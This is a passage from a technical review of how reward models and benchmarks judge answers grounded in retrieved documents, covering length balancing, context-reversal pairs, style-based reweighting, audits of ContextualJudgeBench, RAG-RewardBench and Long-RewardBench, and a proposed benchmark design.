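Franzone and colleagues trained language models with DPO, rather than a classifier with a numerical head, and used the log-probability of each answer as its score, which tends to favour short answers. For the legal test, they divided the log-probability by the answer's length. The effect of the choice of pairs depends on how a model turns an answer into a score, so a classifier may react differently to the same data.

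A language model, Ministral-8B, rewrote the short answers to even out the lengths. It expanded correct refusals to two or three sentences that explained what was missing. It replaced mistaken refusals with confident answers written without the documents. It also replaced bare replies such as "No." with slightly longer ones that still left out the legal rule.

The table shows how often Ministral-8B preferred the better answer after training on different sets of pairs. The general contextual pairs make up 1,600 of the 2,000 pairs in Xu and colleagues' test set.

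| Training pairs | Accuracy on legal pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 59.3% |
| Legal, original | 61.9% |
| General contextual and legal, original | 66.0% |
| General contextual | 67.6% |
| Legal, length-balanced | 81.8% |
| General contextual and legal, length-balanced | 84.9% |

Balancing the lengths accounts for most of the gain. Adding the general pairs to the balanced legal ones raised accuracy by 3.1 points, which is within the margin of error. For Gemma 2-2B, a smaller model, the increase was only 0.3 points.

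But Franzone and colleagues had also rewritten the test pairs with the same model. The accuracy figures come from 280 pairs, 156 from the test set and 124 from the development set. Accuracy rose from 56.4% to 91.7% on the test pairs, which implies a rise from about 63% to 77% on the development pairs. The paper describes all 280 pairs as the length-balanced version, but its list of computing times includes rewriting only for the training and test pairs. If the development pairs kept their original lengths, accuracy rose by about 14 points on pairs that weren't rewritten and 35 on pairs that were.

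The rewriting may have introduced a new shortcut. Ministral-8B wrote the replacement for nearly every mistaken refusal, in both the training and test data, so a model could learn to give low scores to substantive answers in Ministral's style. Some replacements may also be mislabelled, since the paper doesn't describe relabelling them. An answer written from general legal knowledge can be correct, and the passages may support it.

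Replacing the mistaken refusals also removed useful information. In the original data, a refusal was the worse answer in 610 pairs and the better one in 347, so a model had to use the context to get both groups right. After the replacement, a refusal was almost always the better answer, so a model could do well on the legal pairs by always preferring refusals.

The general pairs helped prevent this, because they still included mistaken refusals. The researchers trained the model on both sets and tested it on pairs held out from the data by Xu and colleagues. When the context contained the evidence, the model preferred the answer in 93% of pairs, up from 74% before training. When it didn't, the model preferred the refusal in 78%, up from 30%. Each group contains at most 50 pairs.

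Lengthening the mistaken refusals would have been a better fix. For the laptop question, a mistaken refusal could say that the policy covers phones and repairs but gives no return period for laptops, and that the customer should contact the shop. It would be as long and polite as a correct refusal, so only the laptop passage would show that it was wrong.

The worse answers were important to the training. Franzone and colleagues also trained Ministral-8B to imitate only the better answer in each pair, which raised its accuracy on the held-out pairs from 56.8% to 60.3%. Training on both answers gave 72.7%.

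Completeness remained the weakest criterion. After the full training, accuracy on it was 50.0% in question answering and 44.7% on summaries. Of the 40 errors on these pairs that the researchers reviewed, 55% involved completeness, usually because the model scored a bare conclusion above a fuller answer. They attribute this to a shortage of such examples. The legal training data had only 31 completeness pairs, compared with 715 for refusal. For this test they also used the total log-probability without dividing by length, which penalized longer answers.

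### Pairs whose winner changes with the passage

Balancing lengths removes only one shortcut, but a context reversal removes every shortcut that depends on the answers alone. The reversal uses the same two answers in two contexts, and a different answer wins in each, as with the two laptop drafts under the two versions of the return policy. Each draft's tone and length stay the same when the policy changes, so neither can predict the winner in both cases.

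Pitis and colleagues built their 20,000 examples this way, using written criteria and descriptions of the user's situation as the context. In the only earlier dataset of this kind, people usually preferred the same answer with or without the context, so a model could score well while ignoring it. With reversals, a model that ignores the context gets exactly half of the examples right.

Some models process the context and still never let it affect the ranking. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts, where a(q, r) depends on the question and answer, and g(c, q) depends on the context and question:

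s(c, q, r) = a(q, r) + g(c, q)

Changing the passage changes this score, but it raises or lowers both answers equally. This model is a context-blind scorer, because its ranking stays the same in every context. Let m be its preference for the 30-day draft over the 14-day one:

m = a(q, 30-day draft) − a(q, 14-day draft)

The margin between the better and worse answers is m when the policy supports the 30-day draft and −m when it supports the other. As with a model that ignores a written criterion, the total loss on the two examples can't fall below 1.39, which it reaches when m is 0. The slope of the loss shows how training moves m towards that point:

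slope = 2σ(m) − 1

Suppose the model prefers the 30-day draft by m = 0.8 because it is friendlier. The slope is then about 0.38, which is positive, so training reduces m until it reaches 0. To get the loss below 1.39, the model must use features that connect the answer to the passage, such as whether both give the same return period.

Ordinary pairs don't have this effect. If friendlier answers win 60% of the time in the training data, a small preference for friendliness lowers the loss, so training will keep it.

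Franzone and colleagues found a clear example of a context-blind scorer when they tested their approach on 500 yes-or-no questions about US housing law, each paired with the relevant statute. Before the contextual training, Ministral-8B preferred "Yes" almost every time, so it got 100% of the questions right when the correct answer was "Yes" and 0.3% when it was "No". Afterwards the figures were 60.7% and 74.2%, so the statute now affected its choice. The paper also reports an overall accuracy of 70.4%, which is slightly too high to fit these two figures. The questions differ as well as the statutes, so the test doesn't show whether changing only the statute would reverse the model's answer. Two Qwen models improved by less than 3 points with the same method.

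Pitis and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on their data applied the stated context better than GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. GPT-4 Turbo had generated the examples, and the researchers chose clear cases, so the examples were fairly easy. Neither Coman and colleagues nor Franzone and colleagues trained on exact reversals of retrieved passages, so it is unclear how much such reversals would improve a contextual classifier.

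A developer can create reversals by editing documents. For the laptop pair, the edit must change both the return period and the terms in the policy. If it only changes 14 days to 30, the 30-day draft has the right period but offers a free label that the policy doesn't support, while the other draft has the right fee but the wrong period, so neither is clearly better. The developer must also edit or remove any other passage that repeats the original policy.

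Other criteria need different edits:

- For refusal, the developer can keep the question and both answers fixed, then include the supporting passage once and leave it out once. The six contexts in the legal dataset come close to this, but the models wrote new answers for each context.
- For completeness, the developer can remove a fact. "14 days, and the shop keeps 10% if you have opened the box" beats "14 days" when the policy mentions the fee. Without the fee in the policy, the longer answer contains an unsupported claim and the shorter one wins.
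- For conciseness, it is often easier to change the question. The return period for phones is unnecessary if the customer asks only about laptops, but she needs it if she asks about both.

A classifier can still pass these tests by counting the words an answer shares with the passage. The 14-day draft shares more words with one policy and the 30-day draft with the other, so word overlap alone would rank the drafts correctly both times. To prevent this, some of the worse answers should reuse the passage's words incorrectly, for example "You have 10 days, and the shop keeps 14% if you have opened the box." Some of the better answers should paraphrase the passage.

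### Giving less weight to pairs won on style

Another approach keeps the existing pairs and changes how much the model learns from each. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reduces the weight of a pair when the model seems to rank it by style.

Before training, they use simple rules to make altered copies of the better answer, with the same content but different formatting, wording or tone. During training, they compare the model's margin for the original answer with its margin for each copy. A large change suggests that the model's preference depends on style. The sensitivity of a pair is the average size of this change, plus a penalty for copies that make the worse answer win. The pair's loss is then multiplied by a weight:

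weight = max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity)

Suppose the 14-day draft is a neat bulleted list and scores 1.2 higher than the 30-day draft. If converting the list to plain text reduces that margin to 0.5, the sensitivity is 0.7 and the weight is 0.3. If the margin falls only to 1.1, the weight is 0.9. Every pair has a weight of at least 0.1.

Liu and colleagues trained two classifiers, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on HelpSteer3, a set of general preference pairs, and compared each with a baseline trained on the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. On RM-Bench, the smaller classifier's accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 69.0% for its baseline, and the larger one's was 74.2%, compared with 72.2%. The gains were largest on the hard pairs, where style favours the worse answer, but the smaller classifier still got only 50.0% of these right, compared with 41.3% for its baseline. On RewardBench 2, the larger classifier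 scored 68.0%, almost the same as its baseline's 67.9%.

The weights must be recalculated during training. When they were calculated only once, before training, the smaller classifier scored 66.4% on RM-Bench, worse than with no weighting. Before training, the model hadn't yet learned the shortcuts that the weights were supposed to detect.

None of these tests included retrieved documents. The method could help a contextual classifier rely less on style, but it can't teach it to use the context. A model that judges return periods from memory would rank the answers the same way with plain or bulleted text, so those pairs would keep their full weight. Refusals may need special treatment, because a rule that removes stock phrases could remove the refusal itself. Liu and colleagues altered only the better answers, so they could miss a model that marks down worse answers for their style.

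The weighting encourages the reward model to keep its ranking when only the style of an answer changes. Adding reversals would cover what this method misses by training the model to change its ranking when the relevant facts in the passage change.

### Steps for a new domain

A shop, law firm or hospital building its own pairs could work in this order:

1. Collect real questions and mark every passage that helps to answer each one. Divide the questions into training, development and test sets before generating any answers.
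2. Create at least two contexts for each question, one with the supporting passages and one without. Fill both with passages from the search system that the assistant will use, and check that none of them supplies the missing answer.
3. Have several models answer in each context. Remove any reasoning that the user would not see, and vary the wording of refusals.
4. Label each answer separately for refusal, faithfulness, completeness and conciseness. Have experts check a sample, with extra attention to faithfulness.
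5. Choose pairs by a written rule, and record which criterion decided each one. Set a minimum number of pairs for every criterion, because refusal pairs are likely to outnumber the rest.
6. Count how often the longer answer wins, how often a refusal wins and how often each model's answer wins. Correct any imbalance by choosing different pairs or by rewriting both answers with the same model, and label rewritten answers again.
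7. Add reversals for each criterion, including worse answers that reuse the passage's words.
8. Train a classifier on the finished pairs without the documents. If it scores well above 50% on development pairs, look for the shortcut and return to step 6.
9. Train the contextual classifier on 500 pairs, then 1,000, then 2,000, and track its accuracy on each criterion. Collect more pairs only for the criteria that are still improving.
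10. If style still affects the ranking, try reweighting the pairs during training. Keep some test answers exactly as the models wrote them, so that a gain can't come only from recognising rewritten text.

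## What existing benchmarks measure

ContextualJudgeBench, RAG-RewardBench and Long-RewardBench all measure how well an evaluator ranks answers to questions that come with documents. Their answer pairs are constructed in different ways, and the same classifier can do well on one benchmark and very badly on another. A flaw in the pairs that lets a classifier learn a shortcut in training can also let it score well on a test.

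### How ContextualJudgeBench separates the criteria

Xu and colleagues built ContextualJudgeBench from 1,537 contexts. Its 2,000 pairs are divided into eight splits of about 250 pairs each, five for question answering and three for summarisation. Each split is meant to isolate one step of the hierarchy, so the two answers in a pair should be equal on every earlier criterion and differ on the one being tested.

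Some pairs come from datasets in which people had already rated several answers to the same question. From these, Xu and colleagues chose two answers whose ratings differed clearly on the criterion. Where no ratings existed, they had a language model write an answer with a particular fault, or add the fault to an existing answer.

The last column of the table shows how the 8-billion-parameter Skywork classifier did when Coman and colleagues tested it. (Xu and colleagues also list this classifier, but their figures for it are identical to those for DeepSeek-R1, which suggests a copying error.)

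| Split | Better answer | Worse answer | Average tokens, better / worse | Skywork, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, context has the answer | Answer from the dataset | Refusal by a model | 108 / 95 | 92.8% |
| Refusal, context lacks the answer | Refusal by a model | Invented answer by a model | 64 / 63 | 8.0% |
| Faithfulness, question answering | Answer from the dataset, or one rated faithful | Unfaithful answer by a model, or one rated unfaithful | 99 / 101 | 72.8% |
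| Faithfulness, summaries | Higher human rating | Lower human rating | 97 / 91 | 62.8% |
| Completeness, question answering | Answer from the dataset, or one with nothing marked missing | The same answer with facts removed and padding added, or one marked as missing information | 98 / 113 | 64.4% |
| Completeness, summaries | Higher human rating | Lower human rating | 93 / 89 | 72.9% |
| Conciseness, question answering | Answer from the dataset, or one with nothing marked irrelevant | The same answer with quotations added, or one marked as irrelevant or repetitive | 116 / 281 | 52.5% |
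| Conciseness, summaries | Higher human rating | Lower human rating | 77 / 118 | 48.4% |

The refusals are hard to judge by their wording. In one pair, the question is how to add a line break to a cell in Excel for Mac, and the context lists the keyboard shortcuts. The reason given in the mistaken refusal is that the context doesn't cover different macOS versions or user permissions. In another pair, the question is how far New Hampshire's largest lake lies below Lake Kanasatka, and the reason given in the correct refusal is that the context has no elevations. Both refusals were generated with the same prompt, so the only way to tell which one is right is to check the context.

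The Skywork classifier scored the answer above the refusal in 92.8% of pairs when the context contained the answer. When the context lacked the answer, the classifier preferred the refusal in only 8.0% of pairs, so it still scored the answer higher in 92.0%. The table shows the same calculation for the other general classifiers and the largest RAGferee classifier. The two InternLM models were trained on 2.4 million general preference pairs.

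| Classifier | Prefers the answer when the context has it | Prefers the answer when the context lacks it | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM, 7B | 78.8% | 87.6% | −8.8 |
| InternLM, 20B | 84.4% | 68.8% | 15.6 |
| Skywork, 8B | 92.8% | 92.0% | 0.8 |
| Skywork, 27B | 88.8% | 76.8% | 12.0 |
| RAGferee, 24B | 92.4% | 18.4% | 74.0 |

A scorer that ignores the context and always prefers an answer to a refusal would get 100% on the first refusal split and 0% on the second, and the smaller Skywork model comes close to that. A high score on answerable questions alone is therefore almost no evidence that a classifier uses the context.

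The two refusal splits differ in source dataset and context length as well as in evidence. Contexts average 1,444 tokens when they contain the answer and 418 when they don't, so a classifier trained on some of these pairs could learn to prefer a refusal whenever the context is short. Franzone and colleagues trained on 1,600 of the 2,000 pairs and tested on 373 of the rest, leaving out 27 that exceeded their limit of 4,096 tokens. Their model became much better at both kinds of refusal pair, but part of that improvement could be due to recognising which dataset a question came from.

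### Shortcuts in the other splits

For the faithfulness pairs in question answering, the prompt allowed the unfaithful answer to be true as long as the context didn't support it, which is a good way to separate faithfulness from correctness. But the prompt also allowed irrelevant information, which a classifier can often recognise from the question alone. The 24-billion-parameter RAGferee classifier trained without documents matched the smaller Skywork model's 72.8% on this split, so a classifier can score in the low seventies without having learned to check claims against documents.

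In many of the question-answering pairs, the better answer comes from the dataset and a language model wrote the worse one. A classifier could also pick the better answer in these pairs by recognising the model's style instead of judging the criterion.

The completeness pairs in question answering also differ in conciseness. To write the worse answer, the model was prompted to remove key details and, to keep the lengths similar, expand on other material "with unnecessary or redundant details". In the laptop example, the worse answer might be "You have 14 days, counted from the day on which the courier delivers the laptop to your address", while the better answer gives the 14 days and the 10% fee. A classifier that penalizes padding would choose correctly without detecting the missing fee. The summary pairs isolate completeness better, because both summaries have perfect faithfulness ratings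 and nobody added padding to the worse one.

Length is the biggest problem in the conciseness pairs. For question answering, the better answers average 116 tokens and the worse ones 281. One sentence in the paper describes the better answers as longer, but the length statistics and a later appendix show the opposite. The prompt limited the model to adding 50 words, but the average gap of 165 tokens suggests it often added more. A rule that always picks the shorter answer should do very well, although averages can't show exactly how well. A rule that avoids answers with long quotations would probably do well too.

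General classifiers tend to prefer longer answers, as the smaller InternLM model evidently did when it scored 16.1% on this split. Reversing all its choices would give 83.9%, so a high score might only mean that a classifier prefers shorter answers. The 12-billion-parameter RAGferee classifier had the best score, 86.3%, but the result doesn't show whether it recognised unnecessary material or just penalised length.

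A scorer can reach a respectable average with these shortcuts. Suppose it never uses the context, always prefers an answer to a refusal, and otherwise chooses the shorter answer. If the shorter answer is the correct choice in every conciseness pair and in half of the faithfulness and completeness pairs, it scores 100, 0, 50, 50, 50, 50, 100 and 100 on the eight splits, an average of 62.5%. The best of the four general classifiers averaged 59.7%. The scorer would still fall short of the RAGferee classifiers, which averaged 70.0% to 75.2%, but a difference between two classifiers that both score around 60% is weak evidence of how they differ in using documents.

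The contexts are also fairly short. They average 1,048 tokens, and about 80% have no more than 1,200, so the benchmark mostly tests whether a classifier can use a page or two of text.

### What RAG-RewardBench asks for

Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *RAG-RewardBench*, collected 1,485 pairs from 18 sets of questions. The documents came from six search systems, including Google Search, and 24 language models wrote the answers. Some pairs test general helpfulness and harmlessness, and the rest test four skills specific to RAG:

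- Multi-hop reasoning, in which the answer has to combine facts from several documents.
- Citation, in which each sentence should cite the right source without citing too many.
- Abstention, in which the documents lack the answer.
- Conflict, in which some documents contain false statements that GPT-4o wrote for the test.

Four commercial models scored every answer. Jin and colleagues discarded questions on which the models disagreed too much, averaged the remaining scores and paired answers whose averages differed by 1 to 2 points. The faults in these answers arose naturally, so they are probably closer to a deployed assistant's mistakes than deliberately inserted faults are. But two such answers can differ in tone, detail, length and accuracy at once, so it is hard to tell why one scored higher.

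The criteria also differ from those of ContextualJudgeBench. In a conflict pair, the better answer should state the true fact, even though a retrieved document contradicts it. If the shop's search step returned the real return policy and a forged page promising 60 days, the definition of faithfulness would not determine which page the answer should follow. A classifier could ignore both documents if it had already learned the true fact, which is possible for the famous people and places in many public question sets but not for one shop's policy.

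Jin and colleagues tested 45 reward models and averaged the judges' accuracy over both orders of the answers, so chance is 50% for both judges and classifiers. The best, a 70-billion-parameter Skywork judge, reached 78.3%. They also used seven reward models to choose among 32 answers to multi-hop questions. The models that scored higher on the multi-hop pairs generally chose better answers, with an average correlation of 0.80. This suggests that the multi-hop score is useful for selection, but it doesn't show that the models used the documents to choose.

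The abstention results show how far two tests of what sounds like one skill can diverge:

| General classifier | RAG-RewardBench, abstention | ContextualJudgeBench, context lacks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM, 7B | 66.4% | 12.4% |
| InternLM, 20B | 71.4% | 31.2% |
| Skywork, 8B | 70.5% | 8.0% |
| Skywork, 27B | 82.9% | 23.2% |

The way the pairs were chosen may explain the gap. ContextualJudgeBench always pairs a refusal with a specific answer. RAG-RewardBench chooses pairs by average score, so both answers might decline, one more helpfully than the other. The abstention questions also have no answerable counterparts, so a scorer that always preferred refusals would lose no points on them.

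### What happened when the documents were removed

Coman and colleagues expected their RAGferee classifiers to do well on RAG-RewardBench, but the general classifiers beat them. To find out why, they tested both groups again without the documents. If the benchmark depended on the documents, accuracy should have fallen towards 50%.

| Classifier | With documents | Without documents | Change in points |
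|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM, 7B | 67.3% | 64.1% | −3.2 |
| InternLM, 20B | 68.7% | 65.1% | −3.6 |
| Skywork, 8B | 71.6% | 67.1% | −4.5 |
| Skywork, 27B | 74.1% | 70.0% | −4.1 |
| RAGferee, 7B | 59.2% | 67.1% | +7.9 |
| RAGferee, 12B | 60.5% | 63.3% | +2.8 |
| RAGferee, 14B | 63.1% | 69.2% | +6.1 |
| RAGferee, 24B | 61.5% | 67.9% | +6.4 |

The general classifiers lost about 4 points, while every RAGferee classifier improved. Coman and colleagues conclude that the benchmark may reward general preferences more than grounding in documents. They suspect that the documents are often irrelevant to which answer won, and attribute this to the synthetic data and the way Jin and colleagues selected pairs.

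The first half of that conclusion is well supported. The general classifiers averaged 66.6% with no documents, so a good score on this benchmark is weak evidence that a classifier uses context. But a test can be predictable without documents and still have correct labels, for instance because a careful answer is often both better written and more faithful.

The other possibility is that the RAGferee classifiers transfer poorly. They learned from web passages and from questions without citations, and their training labels didn't cover privacy or forged documents. They averaged 66.9% without documents, slightly above the general classifiers, but fell to 61.1% with documents, while the general classifiers rose to 70.4%. Their whole disadvantage therefore comes from how they react to the documents. Irrelevant documents shouldn't have helped the general classifiers.

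The human check by Jin and colleagues also counts against the idea that the benchmark's labels are mostly wrong. A graduate-level annotator labelled 50 pairs from each of the six groups, and the annotator's labels had an average correlation of 0.84 with the benchmark's. If the labels only record which answer won, and each position wins about equally often, the two sets of labels agreed on about 92% of pairs. The correlation was lowest for multi-hop reasoning, at 0.74. The annotator may have relied on general quality too, since the documents are long.

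Both explanations could be partly right. To separate them, experts could read the documents and relabel the pairs on which adding those documents changed a RAGferee classifier's choice, without seeing the benchmark's labels. Adding the documents lowered the largest classifier's score by 6.4 points, so it went from right to wrong on at least 95 pairs. If the experts mostly agreed with the classifier's new choices, the drop would be due to wrong labels, and if they mostly agreed with the benchmark, it would be due to the classifier's errors on unfamiliar documents.

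Reporting accuracy for each group of pairs would also help. A classifier trained to prefer supported answers might lose points mainly on the conflict pairs, where a false document supports the worse answer. Those lost points would come from the benchmark and the classifier applying different criteria, rather than from a flaw in either.

This audit isn't directly comparable with the earlier experiment on ContextualJudgeBench, because Coman and colleagues removed the documents during training. Removing the documents only at test time would show how much the trained classifiers' scores on ContextualJudgeBench depend on them.

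Coman and colleagues' 500 test pairs are harder to solve by general preference. The four general classifiers scored between 46.6% and 57.0% on them, even when given the documents. But the pairs were selected by the same rules as the RAGferee training data, so they favour the RAGferee classifiers and can't show whether those classifiers transfer to other data.

### Longer documents

ContextualJudgeBench doesn't test contexts as long as a hundred-page shop policy. Tang and colleagues built Long-RewardBench for contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. It has 1,000 pairs of answers and 900 sets of two to four answers to rank, although the paper also gives the total as 2,200 in one place. The tasks include summaries, citations, code, mathematics, safety and questions about documents.

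Half of the pairs come from two different models and half from one model working under different conditions. For questions about documents, Tang and colleagues sometimes removed the passages with the answer before the model wrote its worse response. For summaries, they cut off part of the source text. In the shop's case, the same assistant would answer once with the laptop policy and once without it, when it would have to guess. This is a useful control because the same model writes both answers. The worse answer may still be vague or hesitant, though, and a reward model could detect that without using the policy.

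Tang and colleagues used automatic metrics to decide which answer was better. For summaries, one metric is ROUGE-L, which measures the longest run of words, in order but with gaps allowed, that a text shares with a reference. If the reference says "You have 14 days from delivery", the wrong statement "You have 30 days from delivery" shares five of its six words, while the correct "Two weeks after it arrives" shares none. They chose answers with large differences in score, which should avoid many close calls, but a good paraphrase can still score low and be labelled the worse answer.

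The table shows pairwise accuracy, rounded to whole percentages, for some of the tested models at different context lengths. All of them output their verdicts as text.

| Model | 4k | 8k | 16k | 32k | 64k | 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% | 49% | 58% | 57% | 65% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 61% | 57% | 60% | 64% | 70% | 81% |
| Llama-3.3, 70B | 75% | 60% | 45% | 33% | 46% | 37% |
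| OffsetBias, 8B | 41% | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Con-J, 7B | 65% | 55% | 27% | 17% | 19% | 1% |
| Con-J, 7B, after long-context training | 65% | 55% | 55% | 48% | 53% | 74% |

Scores near zero can't come from poor judgement alone, since guessing would give 50%. Tang and colleagues attribute below-chance scores to the badly formatted verdicts mentioned earlier. Some inputs were also too long for the model. OffsetBias accepts about 8,000 tokens and Con-J was built for 32,000. Much of the improvement after training may therefore come from learning to give readable verdicts.

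More surprisingly, Gemini and the large Qwen model did best on the longest inputs. The mix of tasks probably explains this. In the full benchmark, questions about a single document make up about 4% of the items at 4,000 tokens and 45% at 128,000. Safety items make up 24% at 4,000 tokens and disappear above 16,000. Differences in accuracy between lengths can therefore reflect the tasks as much as the length. When Tang and colleagues looked only at single-document questions, accuracy fell with length. The large Qwen model scored above 90% on the shortest contexts and much lower on longer ones.

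The ranking results also have a problem, because the reported chance levels don't match the definition of the score. Tang and colleagues define the score as the share of answers placed in the correct position. Random guessing would then score 33.3% with three answers and 25% with four, but they report chance levels of 16.7% and 4.2%, which are the probabilities of getting the whole order right. With three answers, the large Qwen model scored 18.9%, which is worse than chance by the first measure and slightly better by the second.

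Classifiers play only a small part in this work. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned two existing classifiers on their long-context data with the Bradley–Terry loss, and both gained about 2 points. They think the classifiers had little room to improve and there was too little new data. A classifier could still miss the one sentence about opened boxes in a long policy, and its score would look normal.

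### Test sets from 2026

Franzone and colleagues built the LegalRewardBench test set from their legal questions. It applies the contextual criteria to a specialist field, and they tried to balance the answer lengths. It has the same weaknesses as their training data, including the rewritten answers.

*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) introduces PFaithBench, which tests models that write answers rather than reward models. It pairs a sufficient and an insufficient context for the same question, and a model should answer when the context is sufficient and decline when it isn't. People checked every test item. The refusal splits of ContextualJudgeBench lack this pairing because their answerable and unanswerable questions come from different datasets. PFaithBench also includes contexts that contradict known facts, for both single-step and multi-step questions, so a model can't always rely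 on its memory.

The table compares the four test sets for reward models.

| Test set | Criteria | Source of labels | Context length | Length control | Tests use of context? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextualJudgeBench | Refusal, faithfulness, completeness, conciseness | Human ratings and faults added by a model | 1,048 tokens on average | Similar averages, except for conciseness | Partly: refusals are right in one split and wrong in another, but on different questions |
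| RAG-RewardBench | Helpfulness, harmlessness, multi-hop reasoning, citation, abstention, conflict | Average scores from four commercial models | Varies with the search system | Pairs chosen by score difference, not length | Weakly: general classifiers average 66.6% without documents |
| Long-RewardBench | Task-specific quality, including citation and safety | Automatic metrics | Up to 128,000 tokens | Balances context length, not answer length | Partly: some worse answers come from damaged contexts |
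| LegalRewardBench | Refusal, faithfulness, correctness, completeness | One language model, with labels compared across three others | Ten passages | Short answers rewritten to be longer | Partly: each question has contexts with and without the evidence, but the answers differ |

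## Designing a benchmark for contextual classifier reward models

None of the four test sets for reward models keeps both answers fixed while the context changes, and none checks whether one score cut-off works across contexts. The five measurements proposed below include both tests, but they are not an established procedure. Each targets a fault in the existing test sets, and most use a method that researchers have tried on judges, general reward models or models that write answers.

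| Measurement | Item | Metric | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by criterion | One context and two answers that differ in one criterion | Pairwise accuracy for each criterion | 50% |
| Separation | The same pairs, ranked by all four scores | Pairwise accuracy in each cell of a 4×4 table | 50% |
| Use of context | Two answers and two contexts that reverse their order | Share of items ranked correctly in both contexts | 25% for guessing, 0% for a context-blind scorer |
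| Comparability | Single answers from many contexts, labelled supported or unsupported | Area under the ROC curve, and calibration error | 50% for the area, none for calibration error |
| Robustness | The use-of-context items with one irrelevant feature changed | Change in joint accuracy, and share of rankings that change | Guessing changes 50% of rankings |

A model with only one overall score can take the same tests, but it fills a single row of the separation table.

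### Pairs that differ in one criterion

It is hard to make an answer worse on one criterion without affecting the others. Suppose the better answer is "You have 14 days, and the shop keeps 10% of the price if you have opened the box." Changing 10% to 20% makes the answer unfaithful, but it also makes it less complete, because the real fee is missing. Adding "for cleaning" after "10% of the price" makes the answer unfaithful but keeps both essential facts. A reader can tell that the reason for the fee is invented only by checking the passage.

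More complete answers tend to be longer and more concise ones shorter, so the benchmark should also include pairs that reverse this pattern. For completeness, the better answer could be "14 days; 10% fee if opened" and the worse one the longer "You can return your laptop within 14 days of the day it arrives". For conciseness, the worse answer could be "Laptops: 14 days, 10% fee if opened. Phones: 30 days" and the better one a longer, full sentence about laptops only.

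*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model told to pad sentences often changed their meaning. It added phrases such as "as is well known", which look like filler but make a new claim. In a first batch of 46 padded sentences, most annotators thought that 67% claimed more or less than the originals. Rewording the prompt three times didn't solve the problem, but a program that rejected phrases on a fixed list cut the share to 11%. In a benchmark pair meant to test conciseness, this kind of padding would also make the padded version less faithful.

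The same researchers tested how seven language-model judges respond to edits when deciding whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits that changed only format, wording or order, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that made the claim broader or more certain. Most earlier tests of judges had measured only stability, which a judge could achieve perfectly by always giving the same verdict.

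Almost any edit changes a classifier's score a little, and pairwise accuracy counts a drop of 0.01 the same as a drop of 2. The benchmark can therefore include neutral edits to measure how much the score changes when faithfulness doesn't. If 95% of neutral edits change the faithfulness score by less than 0.3, for example, the benchmark can report, alongside pairwise accuracy, how many invented claims lower the score by more than 0.3.

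### Ranking every pair with every score

Accuracy on completeness pairs doesn't show that a completeness score measures completeness. To check that, the benchmark ranks all four kinds of pairs with all four scores. In this invented example, each row is a score and each column is a kind of pair:

| Score | Refusal pairs | Faithfulness pairs | Completeness pairs | Conciseness pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
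| Refusal | 88% | 52% | 49% | 51% |
| Faithfulness | 79% | 86% | 47% | 53% |
| "Completeness" | 50% | 51% | 84% | 6% |
| Conciseness | 51% | 49% | 38% | 81% |

The completeness score ranks 84% of completeness pairs correctly, but it also ranks the padded answer higher in 94% of conciseness pairs. The two answers in a conciseness pair contain the same essential facts, so a score that measures completeness should rank the padded one higher only about half the time.

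A rule that always picks the longer answer could produce every score in this row. If the fuller answer is longer in 84% of the completeness pairs and the padded answer is longer in 94% of the conciseness pairs, the rule scores 84% and 6%. It scores about 50% on refusal and faithfulness pairs if their lengths are balanced. Completeness pairs with answers of equal length would show whether the score depends only on length, because the rule would fall to 50% on them. The conciseness score has a milder version of this problem, since its 38% on completeness pairs suggests that it sometimes rewards leaving out a fact.

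Some off-diagonal cells should differ from 50%. Inventing an answer to an unanswerable question is unfaithful, and so is refusing by wrongly stating that the passage lacks the answer. The faithfulness score's 79% on refusal pairs is therefore legitimate. Benchmark designers should write down the expected value of each cell before testing any model.

Accuracy near 50% can also hide large errors that cancel out. If a faithfulness score rises sharply for half of the fuller answers and falls sharply for the rest, its accuracy on completeness pairs is 50%, but it is reacting to completeness or to something that varies with it. Comparing the size of these changes with the size of those after neutral edits would reveal this sensitivity.

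The table uses an old idea from psychological testing, that a measure should agree with other measures of the same trait (convergent validity) and have little relation to measures of unrelated traits (discriminant validity). *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) checks for both by correlating scores from questionnaires for language models.

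Correlating the four scores on ordinary answers takes less work than building pairs, but it can't separate a faulty score from a real association, because faithful answers are often more complete too. Essay marking has the same problem, since a rater's general impression can influence every trait score (a halo effect). *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this effect in 12 language-model judges. The raw halo values ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, mostly because good writers really are good at several things. After correcting for this, the average was 0.26. Pairs that differ in one criterion don't need this correction, which is fragile. The same human raters had values of 0.00 to 0.26 under one calibration and 0.36 to 0.59 under another.

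If a score does badly on its own pairs, probing can help find out why. A probe is a small model trained to recover a property from a network's hidden states. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) introduces MRMBench, which has six probing tasks for different dimensions of preference. If a probe can recover completeness but the completeness score doesn't reflect it, a new output head may be enough. If the probe fails too, the network may need more training.

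Pairs in which two criteria conflict are a stricter test of whether a model scores the two criteria separately, because the two scores should rank the answers in opposite orders. The short laptop answer and the fuller one with the invented free label are one such pair. Random guessing gets both rankings right 25% of the time, and a model that gives the same score for both criteria never does.

These pairs matter most for models that take the criterion as part of the input, because they may fall back on their usual preference. *Omni-Reward* (2025) first recorded which answer generative models preferred with no stated criterion. It then compared their accuracy on pairs where a stated criterion agreed with that preference and pairs where it conflicted. Accuracy on the conflicting pairs was lower by an average of 26% for GPT-4o-mini and 19% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

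### Swapping the context

The benchmark includes context reversals to test whether the classifier uses context. For example, the classifier ranks the two laptop drafts under each version of the return policy.

| Scorer | Right in both contexts | Right in one | Right in neither | Single accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Context-blind | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |

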